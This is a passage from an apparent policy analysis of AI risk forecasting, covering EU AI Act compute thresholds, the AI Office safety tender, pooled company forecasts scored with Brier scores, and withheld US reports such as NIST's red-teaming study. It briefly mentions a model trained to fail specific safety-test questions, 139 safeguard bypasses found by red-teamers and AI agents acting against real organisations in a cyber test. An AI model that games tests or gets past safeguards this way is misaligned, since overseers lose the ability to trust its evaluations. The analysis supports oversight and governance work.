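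The top of the range for the 2026 dates was never very plausible. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports at least 324 known models that were likely above 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of the legal threshold. Reaching 2,007 models above the legal threshold by August 2026 would have required six times as many models, all above a threshold 100 times higher, in about 15 months. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a much narrower forecast of 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028. If that is even roughly right, 2,007 was far too high for 2026.

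A public list of models with systemic risk could help to settle the question. Article 52(6) of the Act, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 52.6*, requires the Commission to publish one and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list won't match the projection exactly, because it would leave out models that companies never offer in the EU, and developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

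Even with a complete list, people could disagree about which models had crossed the line, because outsiders usually have to estimate training compute. They commonly multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to run the model forwards to make a prediction and four to work backwards to correct it. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the threshold.

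The other method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed they achieved. The two methods' results can differ by a factor of two. Nine of the 33 models on Epoch's list have estimates below 2 × 10²⁵, so errors of that size could change the count substantially. Erben and colleagues suggest that companies report both figures and that the regulator use their geometric mean. A model with estimates of 0.8 and 1.2 × 10²⁵ would be counted at 0.98 × 10²⁵, just under the threshold.

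### The advice to raise the threshold

Erben and colleagues wanted the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Because the projection put far more models than that above 10²⁵, they recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶.

Public data allow a rough check of that advice too. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10²⁶, and eight other models have no numerical estimate, so the new threshold would at first have covered between two and ten of the listed models. Epoch AI's median projection for the start of 2027 is about 30 notable models above 10²⁶, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The threshold could have gone from covering too few models to covering too many in about 18 months.

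Erben and colleagues expected something like this and recommended reviews twice a year. They also suggested that regulators publish non-binding projections of future thresholds, based on training compute growing four- to five-fold a year, to help companies plan ahead. These would be public forecasts by the regulator itself, but they could have gone wrong quickly. A threshold of 10²⁶ in mid-2025 would have risen to between 4 and 5 × 10²⁶ by mid-2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, as the largest known training run, so the rule might have covered only one publicly known model. Larger runs almost certainly exist, but companies now disclose very little about training compute, and a regulator relying on public figures would have had trouble identifying them.

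The authors are frank about how quickly their advice could date. They write that a year earlier their recommendations would probably have been different.

### The AI safety tender

The AI Office's safety tender mostly covers measuring what models can do now, but some of the work could produce forecasts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gives the tender's value as €9,080,000. licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a July listing on a tender website, gives an estimated value of €9,330,000. The Commission may have raised the budget by €250,000, or the two figures may include different things. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reports that the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU technology fund, and that bids were due by 25 August 2025.

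Five of the six lots each cover one kind of risk:

1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
2. Offensive cyber operations
3. Loss of human control over AI
4. Harmful manipulation of people
5. Sociotechnical risks, which arise from the way people and institutions use AI

The sixth lot is for software, cloud support and methods for testing models as agents, which act over many steps instead of answering a single question.

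The tender notice, European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), lists similar tasks for the first five lots, though their scope varies:

| Task | Product | Could it include a forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops on risk modelling | Risk models, scenarios and thresholds | Yes, if a model gives the chance of each step towards harm |
| New evaluation tools | Tests private to the Commission | No, they measure existing models |
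| Use of public evaluations | Existing tests fitted into the risk framework | No |
| Standard procedure | A method and a reporting template | No |
| Studies on demand | Red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave) and studies of how much AI helps people do harm | Probably not |
| Risk monitoring | Regular briefings on new models, incidents and safeguards | Yes, if the briefings look ahead |

The Commission has a good reason to keep the tests private. If the questions in a biology test leak, they can end up in a company's training data, and the next model may score well because it has seen the answers. A company that wanted to look safe could also train a model to fail those particular questions. Private tests reduce both problems, but they also make it harder for outsiders to notice a bad test, such as one that marks a dangerous answer as harmless. Such errors matter because the AI Office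 can use the results as grounds to restrict a model.

Secrecy is harder to justify for the risk thresholds. Companies can't plan for a standard they haven't seen, and publishing a threshold, such as a model's ability to find and exploit software flaws unaided, wouldn't reveal the test questions. The notice describes only the new tools as "private", so it is unclear what the Commission will do with the scenarios, thresholds and briefings.

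The monitoring briefings may have been partly a response to a lack of staff. The chairs of the Code of Practice, the rulebook the companies can sign, complained in July 2025 that at the AI Office "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". Their statement appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web copy of the Code's safety rules. The chairs wanted an in-house foresight unit staffed by people who had worked on advanced AI. Contractors can write briefings sooner than the Commission can recruit such people, but they may take much of what they learn with them when the contract ends.

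Web searches up to December 2026 found no award notice or names of winning bidders. The Commission normally has to publish a notice within 30 days of signing a contract of this size, so either it signed late or the searches missed the notice. The tender notice doesn't contain the ownership or confidentiality terms, which would be in the specifications and the draft contract. Under the Commission's standard service contract, the EU owns results created for it and contractors must protect confidential information. If the tender follows that model, the AI Office has roughly as much control over the work as DSIT has over RAND's. A bidder would also want to know whether it could reuse its methods for other clients, who might include the companies the AI Office is going to test.

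### Company forecasts under Measure 1.1

Companies can voluntarily sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. A company with systemic-risk models that follows the code's safety chapter must write a safety framework that defines systemic risk tiers, which are levels of dangerous capability. Under Measure 1.1, the framework must estimate, for each risk with tiers, when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached.

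Suppose a company has four tiers for biological risk and its most dangerous model has reached tier 2. The company must estimate when it will have a model that goes beyond tier 2. Once it has one, it must make a new estimate for the next tier. The wording refers to models a company "will have", so it appears to include models that exist only inside the company.

The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must give its assumptions and uncertainties. An answer of "between 2027 and 2029" would comply, but it could not be scored as a forecast. A distribution that puts 20% on 2027, 50% on 2028 and 30% on later years could be scored if the tier has a clear test.

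Companies know things about their future models that no outside forecaster does. Erben and colleagues estimate that companies plan infrastructure three to 12 months before training starts, and that training takes two to six months. A company may therefore know the rough size of a model five to 18 months before it is finished. Erben and colleagues also mention a quicker way to test companies' foresight. The regulator would ask a company to predict a model's test results before full training begins, and could check the prediction within months.

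But the company also controls much of the outcome. It writes the tiers, runs many of the tests and chooses when to train. If it has given the regulator a forecast of 2029 and its 2027 model is close to the threshold, it has a reason to decide that the model falls just short. It may also prefer to forecast a late date because an early one could bring closer supervision, or an early date because investors like to hear of fast progress.

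### The plan for a common forecast

On 27 March 2026 the AI Office and companies that had signed the Code discussed a plan for making these estimates. The companies would forecast when models will pass higher risk tiers, and their answers would be pooled anonymously into an aggregate forecast. The plan involved the Forecasting Research Institute, which already collects and combines individual forecasts for its LEAP panel. Measure 1.1 of the Code lets a company take into account aggregate forecasts and surveys produced with other companies.

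If the AI Office pays the institute, it would be commissioning the forecast. If the companies or a donor pay, the AI Office would be using regulation to get forecasts that other governments have to buy.

The Code addresses some of the companies' obvious questions about the plan. A company can't simply copy the pooled figure into its framework, because the measure covers the company's own models and tiers. A company also doesn't break the Code merely by guessing wrong. Under one of the recitals, the explanatory clauses at the start, the AI Office will treat information about future developments as subject to change.

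Competition law is a harder problem, because rivals that tell each other when their next big models will be ready could be breaking it, and a voluntary code can't exempt them. A common solution is to have a neutral body collect the figures and return only a combined one, which is presumably part of the reason to use an outside institute.

Lawyers may have become more nervous since March. The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A company that forecasts a 60% chance of reaching a dangerous tier next year might reasonably expect to receive such a request.

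Searches up to December 2026 found no published decision on the pool. The companies' taskforce met again on 17 July. CADE, a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy, summarised the meeting in *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The summary lists the topics as monitoring models after release, copyright, and "marginal-risk clauses". It also mentions an update on "ongoing initiatives", which might have included the forecasts. The AI Office may have dropped the plan, or may already be running the pool unannounced.

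The marginal-risk clauses cover cases in which a company might change its safety approach because a competitor has released a capable but possibly unsafe model. A pooled forecast that some company will soon cross a dangerous tier could therefore give every company an argument for preparing to relax its own safeguards. The AI Office stressed at the July meeting that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances.

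The Commission does publish advice on the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) came out on 28 October and includes a detailed checklist for deciding who in a company is responsible for which risks. Measure 1.1 also requires frameworks to describe how companies allocate this responsibility. The Commission could publish a similar guide to the timeline estimates, asking every company to use probabilities and the same dates, without revealing any company's plans.

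### A worked example

Each company defines its own tiers, so the estimates in their frameworks are for different events. One company's third tier might be close to another's second, and an average of their dates would be meaningless. A useful pool needs every company to forecast the same event, such as whether an independent tester will find, by 31 December 2028, that at least one AI model on the EU market can carry out a specified cyberattack without human help.

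Suppose that five companies give this event probabilities of 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90%.

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Median of the five (30%) | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Mean of the five (42%) | 0.34 | 0.18 |

If the event happens, the median scores 0.49, almost twice as bad as a forecast of 50%. The individual scores range from 0.81 to 0.01. If the AI Office keeps only the median, it will learn that the industry as a whole was too doubtful, but not that one company thought the event very likely and another thought it very unlikely. The office would want to know both before reading those companies' next frameworks.

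The mean does better than the median here if the event happens and worse if it doesn't. The mean's Brier score is never worse than the average of the individual scores, which here is 0.42 if the event happens and 0.26 if it doesn't. The mean's score is better by 0.086 in both cases, which is the variance of the five forecasts, so taking the mean helps more when the companies disagree more. The median has no such guarantee, and if the event happens its score of 0.49 is worse than the 0.42 average.

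In return, the median is harder for a company with an extreme forecast to manipulate. If the company at 90% exaggerated to 100%, the median would stay at 30%, while the mean would rise to 44%.

A badly worded question would mislead officials far more than the wrong kind of average. Suppose the five companies had each given the chance that their *own* model would pass the test. The chance that at least one model passes would be at least 90%, the highest figure given. If the five outcomes were independent, it would be 1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.1), or about 98%. An official who saw only the median of 30% would wrongly think it unlikely that any model would pass.

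Anonymity is also hard to guarantee in such a small group. The chairs drafted the safety rules on the assumption that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to them. If five companies took part and the published mean was 42%, a company that answered 90% could work out that the other four averaged 30%. If that company then left and the others kept their answers, the new mean would be 30%, and anyone who compared the two means could calculate that it had answered 90%. Publishing only the median, and only when enough companies take part, would make these calculations harder.

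### Confidentiality and public access

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and others who help apply the Act to keep what they learn from companies confidential, especially trade secrets and information whose release would harm investigations or public security. A clause in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the law as amended in July 2026, extends this protection to information companies provide under the rules on systemic risk. The Code applies it to everything signatories send the AI Office, including their risk-tier estimates. Companies have to give the AI Office their full frameworks, but the public gets at most a summary.

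The same article requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they collected it for. This could make forecasts impossible to score. If the AI Office collected a 2026 estimate only to assess that year's framework, it might delete the estimate when the 2027 version arrived, long before the date the forecast was for. The Office would avoid this problem by stating at the outset that one purpose of collecting forecasts is to compare them with events.

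Regulation 1049/2001 lets EU citizens and residents request documents held by the Commission. The Commission has 15 working days to answer, which it can extend by another 15 in exceptional cases. If it refuses or doesn't reply, the requester can ask it to reconsider, then complain to the European Ombudsman or go to the EU's General Court. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine public security. It must also refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Another exception covers documents about decisions the Commission hasn't yet made, but only if release would seriously undermine its decision-making. If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest.

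A request for one company's forecast would probably fail on commercial grounds, since the date of a major new model is valuable to competitors. The Commission would find it much harder to withhold the pooled figure, at least if enough companies took part. The regulation covers only documents that the Commission has. If the Forecasting Research Institute kept the individual answers and gave the Commission only the median, nobody could get those answers by asking the Commission, but the AI Office couldn't use them to judge the companies either.

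### The Ecorys copyright study

An access request can lead to the release of a study that has gone unpublished for years. In January 2014 the Commission gave the Dutch consultancy Ecorys a €360,000 contract to study whether online piracy reduces legal sales. Ecorys delivered a report of about 300 pages in May 2015, but the Commission didn't publish it. Felix Reda, then a member of the European Parliament, came across the 2013 tender notice and requested the study on 27 July 2017. According to Reda, the Commission missed two deadlines. Reda put a copy online in September. The official publication date is 22 September 2017, 57 days after the request and more than two years after delivery.

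Reda summarised the study as finding no evidence that piracy displaces sales, except for recent blockbuster films. A survey can be too imprecise to detect a real effect, so this doesn't show that piracy does no harm. But the finding was inconvenient for the Commission, which was then proposing that websites filter what users upload, partly on the grounds that copyright owners were losing money.

The Commission may have held the study back for that reason. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, drew attention to a 2016 paper on film piracy by two Commission economists, which used the study's data on films, the one area where there was evidence of lost sales. This is consistent with officials choosing what to release according to its findings. The Commission could also have been embarrassed by the quality of the work, since an econometrician who commented on Reda's post thought the study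 had serious statistical problems. TNW (2017) reported that the study didn't settle the piracy debate. No public document shows an official deciding to withhold the study, so "suppressed" remains an inference, though a much better supported one than for any of the AI studies.

The study's dates are also misleading. The University of Amsterdam's repository dates *Estimating displacement rates of copyrighted content in the EU* (van der Ende, Poort and colleagues) to 2014 and lists the EU's Publications Office as publisher. A reader who saw only that record would think the study was published a year before Ecorys delivered it.

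Reda could ask for the study because the tender notice was public. Anyone who wants the AI Office's risk briefings can likewise cite the safety tender's reference number, EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032, although the Commission could withhold parts that would help an attacker. The Joint Research Centre's internal study from 2024 may be easier to obtain. Its title is known, and the editors have confirmed that it exists. The Commission has also since issued its guidelines on general-purpose models, so it would struggle to argue that releasing a preliminary study would seriously undermine a decision it has yet to make.

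## Three US government reports: one disowned, one withheld, one stopped

No public document shows a Commission official deciding to withhold the Ecorys study. The US government, by contrast, openly stopped one of its own long-range reports. In August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, announced that it had judged a draft of the next *Global Trends* report politically biased and was closing the unit responsible for it.

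The State Department paid a small company, Gladstone AI, for a study of AI risks, and the company published it with a disclaimer that it was not government policy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency in the Department of Commerce, never released its study of weaknesses in AI systems.

| Report | Who wrote it | Public? | Forecasts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone's action plan, February 2024 | A company, with State Department money | Yes | A few, loosely worded |
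| NIST red-teaming study, around the end of 2024 | Researchers working with NIST | No | No, it tested existing systems |
| *Global Trends*, 2025 edition | Intelligence officials | No | Unknown, but earlier editions contained scenarios |

### How Gladstone got the commission

Gladstone helped create the demand for its own report. According to TIME, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the company, began briefing US officials about AI in 2021. Many officials agreed the risks were serious but said another team or department was responsible for them. Late that year the brothers found the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. After further briefings, the bureau invited proposals for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors.

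The State Department's public notice, *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security* (2022), invited proposals between 26 October and 28 November 2022 for a single award of up to $250,000. The department wanted an assessment of the security risks of advanced AI, including misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The notice's summary doesn't mention probabilities or the benefits of AI, so the report was likely to be gloomy whoever won. Other US groups could apply, but a company that had already briefed the bureau would have known what worried its officials.

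The notice offered a cooperative agreement, a type of grant that lets officials take a substantial part in the work. Gladstone also describes the money as a grant, though TIME calls the award a contract. The difference matters because under federal grant rules a recipient can normally claim copyright in what it writes, while the government gets a free licence to use it. Gladstone therefore probably started with much stronger rights over its report than RAND Europe, whose infrastructure research belongs to DSIT. The signed agreement could have added restrictions, but if so they didn't stop Gladstone from publishing.

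Gladstone submitted a 128-page survey of AI technology on 3 November 2023 and a 247-page action plan on 26 February 2024. It gave TIME an advance copy of the plan, then put the plan on its own website on 11 March. The plan cites the survey as "Deliverable 2", so there was presumably a Deliverable 1, which may have been only a work plan.

### The disclaimer

*Defense in Depth*, the action plan (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), states on its first page that it was produced "for review" by the State Department and that its authors' views "do not reflect" those of the department or the government. The earlier survey has a slightly weaker disclaimer, that its authors' views "do not necessarily reflect" the department's. A State Department official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the report and stressed that it didn't represent the government's views.

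The department disowned the report only in this limited sense. Grant recipients routinely print such disclaimers, and the department had good reason to want one, since companies and foreign governments might otherwise have thought that the United States was planning to adopt Gladstone's proposals. Gladstone proposed a new agency to license advanced AI models, a legal limit on the computing power used to train them, and possible jail time for publishing the inner workings of powerful models. Greg Allen, an AI policy expert at a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the limit on training.

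But the disclaimer did little to stop people from associating the report with the government. TIME and CNN both mentioned the government's role in their headlines. Gladstone got much of the authority of an official report, and the department could still avoid responsibility for anything in it that proved wrong.

Whether the bureau added AI to its list isn't public, and the department didn't answer TIME's question about the decision. In 2024 the same office offered $2 million, eight times Gladstone's award, for work on protecting AI research from theft and attack, according to the State Department's *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development*. Poor security at AI companies was one of Gladstone's main themes, so the bureau may have taken that part of the report seriously, or it may have planned the programme anyway.

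### Two hundred conversations

Harris and colleagues spent 13 months on the action plan and spoke with more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian officials, cloud computing companies, security experts and staff at the leading AI companies. Some of the most alarming material came from AI company employees who spoke anonymously. One described their company's approach to safety as lax. Another thought their company couldn't contain the AGI it expected to build soon.

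These people had good reasons to stay anonymous. In *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024), Jeremie Harris said that many of them expected to lose their influence inside their companies if they complained in public. He also called Gladstone a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their employers would avoid a catastrophe. That is useful, but it's a poor way to find out what the average researcher thinks, because worried people have more reason to get in touch.

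Edouard Harris has said that the team looked for reasons to change its mind and instead found reasons not to. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz already agreed with most of the findings, but thought Gladstone's presentation of them wouldn't convince an informed sceptic.

The authors also had possible conflicts of interest. Gladstone sells briefings to officials, and parts of the plan recommend that the government spend heavily on educating officials about AI. Mark Beall, the third author, had left the company to start a political action committee that campaigned for AI safety laws and launched the day the report came out. Neither fact makes the findings wrong. TIME reported both, and nobody could have weighed them against the findings if the report had been secret.

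Publication also let Gladstone correct a misunderstanding. The plan uses "AI breakout timelines", the time someone would need to train a system from scratch that equals the best existing one. In one example, the rules aim to keep this at 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions. Some readers mistook the computing limits in such examples for proposals. In a comment on *On the Gladstone Report*, one of the report's authors explained that all the numerical thresholds were illustrative. Mowshowitz, who had made this mistake, replied that warnings to that effect should appear wherever someone might see a number on its own.

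### The 4 to 20% estimates

The report's best-known numbers came from AI company staff. According to CNN's Egan, in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, Gladstone privately asked experts at leading AI companies to estimate the chance that something would go wrong with AI during 2024 and have "global and irreversible effects". Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Gladstone acknowledged in the report that the estimates were informal and probably subject to significant bias.

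No such incident happened in 2024, so the Brier scores are easy to calculate:

| Estimate | Score, given that nothing happened | Score if it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 4% | 0.0016 | 0.92 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both ends of Gladstone's range score well, but so would almost any low number, and someone who knew nothing about AI would have scored perfectly by answering 0%.

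One quiet year is also weak evidence about whether 4% or 20% was the better estimate. The chance of a quiet year was 96% if the lower estimate was right and 80% if the higher one was, a ratio of only 1.2. Someone who had considered the two estimates equally plausible should now favour the lower one by about 55 to 45. They would need 13 quiet years in a row to favour it by ten to one, assuming the chance stayed the same every year, which is a bad assumption for AI.

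It isn't clear what the experts were asked. Edouard Harris described the poll differently in a thread quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), saying that Gladstone polled "a handful" of researchers in December 2023 on the chance that "we end up on a path to" a catastrophic outcome during 2024. That question can't be resolved yet, because a decision a company made in 2024 might lead to a disaster in 2030, and a researcher who had given 20% could then say that the estimate was reasonable.

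The word "catastrophic" is also ambiguous. Mowshowitz pointed out that a catastrophe can fall far short of human extinction. If the word meant at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, he would have put the chance for 2024 near the low end of the 4 to 20% range. He would have considered that range crazy as an estimate of the risk of extinction that year.

The forecasters were anonymous, so nobody can check their records. A range also shows only the highest and lowest answers. If five people had answered 4, 4, 5, 5 and 20%, the median would be 5%, but a reader of the headlines might assume that the typical expert said about 12%, the midpoint of the range.

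### Gladstone's longer forecasts

The November 2023 survey has had less attention, but its prediction is more interesting. Harris, Harris and Beall (2023), in *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories*, list three abilities that worried researchers at the leading companies: carrying out catastrophic malware attacks, helping to design biological weapons, and directing swarms of humanlike autonomous agents. They considered it "very likely" that AI systems would show at least some of these abilities within three years.

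| Claim | Deadline | Probability | Can it be scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shows at least some of the three abilities | November 2026 | "Very likely" | Roughly |
| AI introduces risks on the level of weapons of mass destruction | About November 2027 | "Plausibly" | No |
| AI matches or exceeds people at all economically useful tasks | About November 2028 | Company staff "consider it plausible" | No |

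The first deadline passed last month. AI models now routinely direct teams of other AI agents, which arguably fits the third ability. AISI has also disclosed that agents acted against real organisations during one of its cyber tests. So the prediction probably came true, although someone could dispute this by insisting on "catastrophic" attacks or "humanlike" agents.

In US intelligence reports, "very likely" means 80–95%. Gladstone didn't say it was using that scale, but a forecast of 87.5%, the middle of that range, would score about 0.016 if the claim came true and 0.77 if it didn't. Gladstone deserves some credit because, in late 2023, when AI agents were still clumsy, this was a much riskier prediction than saying the world would probably get through the next year.

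The third claim is hardly Gladstone's own forecast, since it reports what company staff thought plausible. If AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2028, Gladstone will still have reported those opinions correctly.

### The red-teaming study that NIST did not release

Gladstone warned regulators not to rely too heavily on tests of AI models, because a test can reveal a dangerous ability but can't prove that none exists. NIST's unreleased study was a test of this kind, not a forecast, so it can't be given a Brier score.

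The study came from a two-day red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024. About 40 researchers tried to make several AI systems misbehave. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, a company that organises AI safety tests. Representatives of the companies whose systems were tested also attended. The participants found 139 new ways to get round the systems' safeguards. This count shows that the safeguards had many gaps, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

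The exercise also tested NIST's own guide to the risks of generative AI, which sorts them into categories such as privacy and false information. Some categories were reportedly too vague to use. That finding may have been the study's most useful result for other testers, and publishing it would not have helped attackers.

The only public first-hand confirmation from a named website is *unofficial publication* (2025), on a Williams College blog. In it, a participant wrote that the group's report on the weaknesses "was never published", noted that this was in January 2025, and told readers to draw their own conclusions.

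WIRED gave a fuller account in August 2025, which The Decoder summarises in *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had already been "very difficult" under President Biden, and compared the situation to past political interference in climate and tobacco research. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

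If the sources are right, officials probably first decided to withhold the report before Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025. In that case, they would have been guessing what their next bosses would dislike. Nobody in the new administration would have had to read the report, let alone ban it, although new officials could have released it afterwards and apparently didn't.

The sources disagree on the supposed cause of the conflict. One participant suspected opposition to work on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Another theory was that the government had become more interested in whether AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction. General hostility to red-teaming is a less convincing explanation, because the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for this kind of testing.

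An ordinary security concern could also explain why the report was withheld. A list of working attacks is useful to criminals, and testers commonly give companies time to fix problems before publishing. But that would justify only a delay of months or a version with the attacks removed, and most of the tested systems have had many updates by now. NIST hasn't publicly given this reason.

The evidence for suppression is stronger here than for any of the British studies, because people in a position to know say that the report existed and that officials withheld it for political reasons. But this evidence still depends largely on anonymous sources. An email recording the decision would settle the matter, and an explanation from NIST might too.

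### Instructions on wording

The Action Plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that companies and agencies use to manage AI risks. The red-teamers had used a companion to this framework, so a report published in mid-2025 would have presented its results in terms that the White House wanted to revise.

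WIRED had reported similar changes in March 2025. NIST had sent new instructions to outside researchers working with the US AI Safety Institute, a NIST body that tested AI models. NIST dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted these researchers to have, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

Officials wrote in the Action Plan that they wanted to protect free speech and make sure that the AI systems the government buys pursue truth rather than a social agenda. Many Republicans believed that earlier officials had used "misinformation" as an excuse to pressure social media companies into removing lawful opinions, so they saw taking the word out of a federal guide as removing a political bias. Critics replied that the new instructions imposed their own bias and would make it harder for researchers to study real harms, such as discrimination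 by AI systems that screen job applicants.

The instructions could affect forecasts even though they didn't ban anyone from studying these subjects, because forecasters often depend on official categories to judge whether a forecast came true. Suppose NIST had tested AI models every year and reported that 40% of them produced misinformation on request. Someone could forecast that the share would fall below 20% by 2028. If NIST then dropped the category, or merged it into a broader one called "inaccurate output", nobody could resolve the forecast properly. A change of wording does less harm if the agency keeps the same test and publishes a table matching the old categories to the new ones.

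### The end of Global Trends

*Global Trends* was one of the few places where the US government regularly published its view of the distant future. The National Intelligence Council, ODNI's senior group of analysts, had produced an edition every four or five years since 1997, each looking 15 to 20 years ahead. Officials wrote the reports themselves instead of commissioning them. The reports also differed from the intelligence agencies' forecasting tournaments, in which people give probabilities for precise questions.

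The last edition, *Global Trends 2040*, came out in 2021. It forecast that AI would improve almost every aspect of life by 2040, including health care, transport and education, and also discussed AI's effects on jobs and warfare. It gave a date for these claims but no measurable way to test them. The report ended with five scenarios for the world in 2040. In one, a climate-related food crisis pushes countries to cooperate.

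All this was more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The next edition would have been the first *Global Trends* since chatbots came into wide use, and anything it contained about AI is still secret.

On 20 August 2025, ODNI announced that it would close the Strategic Futures Group, the unit that produced the series, as part of a much larger reorganisation. According to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025), ODNI had nearly 2,000 employees when Tulsi Gabbard became director that February, and would have about 1,300 after the reorganisation. In ODNI's *ICYMI*, a collection of statements supporting the changes, Representative Pat Fallon of Texas says the office had become "severely overgrown".

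Gabbard's team reviewed the 2025 draft and found that it broke professional standards for analysis. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* also accuses the unit itself of neglecting its purpose, and says members of a "deep state" used it to push a partisan agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

This mixes up two complaints. Written standards forbid intelligence analysts to shape an assessment to support a political agenda. If the analysts who wrote the draft did that, Gabbard had a good reason to reject it. But an honest forecast can also be inconvenient for the president. Analysts who expect droughts to cause wars in the 2030s aren't necessarily biased just because the president wants more oil drilling. ODNI hasn't said which standards the draft broke or quoted a sentence from it.

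Former officials offered another explanation. They told *The New York Times* that findings about the threat of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. They may be right, but outsiders can't check this explanation either without the draft. Nothing public suggests that the draft's treatment of AI was the problem.

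Cost doesn't explain the closure very well. The fact sheet gives estimated savings for several other offices, including $7 million a year for a centre on foreign influence and $40 million for an intelligence university, but none for the Strategic Futures Group. Officials could still reasonably have thought a unit whose main product appeared once every four years wasn't worth keeping.

Gabbard had already tightened her control over the council's other work. In Axios' *Scoop* (2025), published that June, an intelligence official said everything the council produced now needed approval from Gabbard or her deputy, which had slowed the flow of intelligence to "a trickle". An ODNI official replied that it was normal for the director or deputy to review reports, and that the reviews had become more thorough because the council's leaders had failed to keep politics out of the office.

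ODNI gave two different reasons for removing those leaders. The official who spoke to Axios said it was for their "inability to remove political priorities from the workplace". In the August fact sheet, ODNI says Gabbard removed them for leaking classified information to reporters. Both could be true, but only political bias in their reports would cast doubt on the council's analysis.

ODNI still publishes assessments of nearer-term threats. It released its Annual Threat Assessment on 18 March 2026, the day Gabbard testified about it to a Senate committee.

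### What a contractor may publish

Federal contracts are usually stricter than the grant rules that helped Gladstone, but they vary a good deal. Under the standard data clause in the government's procurement regulation, a contractor can generally publish material it first produced under the contract, unless the law or another part of the contract forbids it. The government gets unlimited rights to use the same material. If officials want more control, they can use a "special works" clause, under which the contractor needs written permission to release anything it produces. The regulation suggests this clause for reports and studies that involve no research or experiments, so officials could easily apply it to a review of other people's forecasts. (The government began rewriting the regulation in 2025, and newer contracts may have different wording.)

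The Defense Department's clause is broader, covering any unclassified information about the contract, not just the deliverable. The contractor must request approval at least ten business days before the planned release, but the clause sets no deadline for the answer. It exempts information that is already public and work that officials have agreed in writing is fundamental research.

A forecasting group working under this clause might estimate a 30% chance that AI will be able to run a military supply chain by 2029. The group would need approval to publish that estimate, even if every fact behind it came from newspapers, unless officials had agreed beforehand that the work was fundamental research.

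The department sensibly wants to check first because harmless details can be revealing when combined, and a contractor may not know which project its forecast is meant to support.

### Classification

Officials can also classify a report, which makes it illegal for people with authorised access to give it to anyone who lacks clearance. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows this only if the government owns or controls the information and it concerns a listed subject, such as military plans, intelligence methods or weaknesses in important systems. An authorised official must also be able to describe how releasing the information could damage national security.

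The order forbids officials to classify information to hide an error or avoid embarrassment. Outsiders would find this hard to enforce, because they can't judge whether a secret forecast is dangerous or just embarrassing. Courts can review the decision, but they usually defer to officials on national security.

A forecast built entirely from public data can become classified if a government analyst adds secret information or if it reveals what the government is worried about. An agency could often keep the public analysis unclassified by asking for the secret additions in a separate document. *Global Trends* was an unclassified series, so its authors presumably expected the public to read at least most of the 2025 edition.

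### The exemption for internal deliberations

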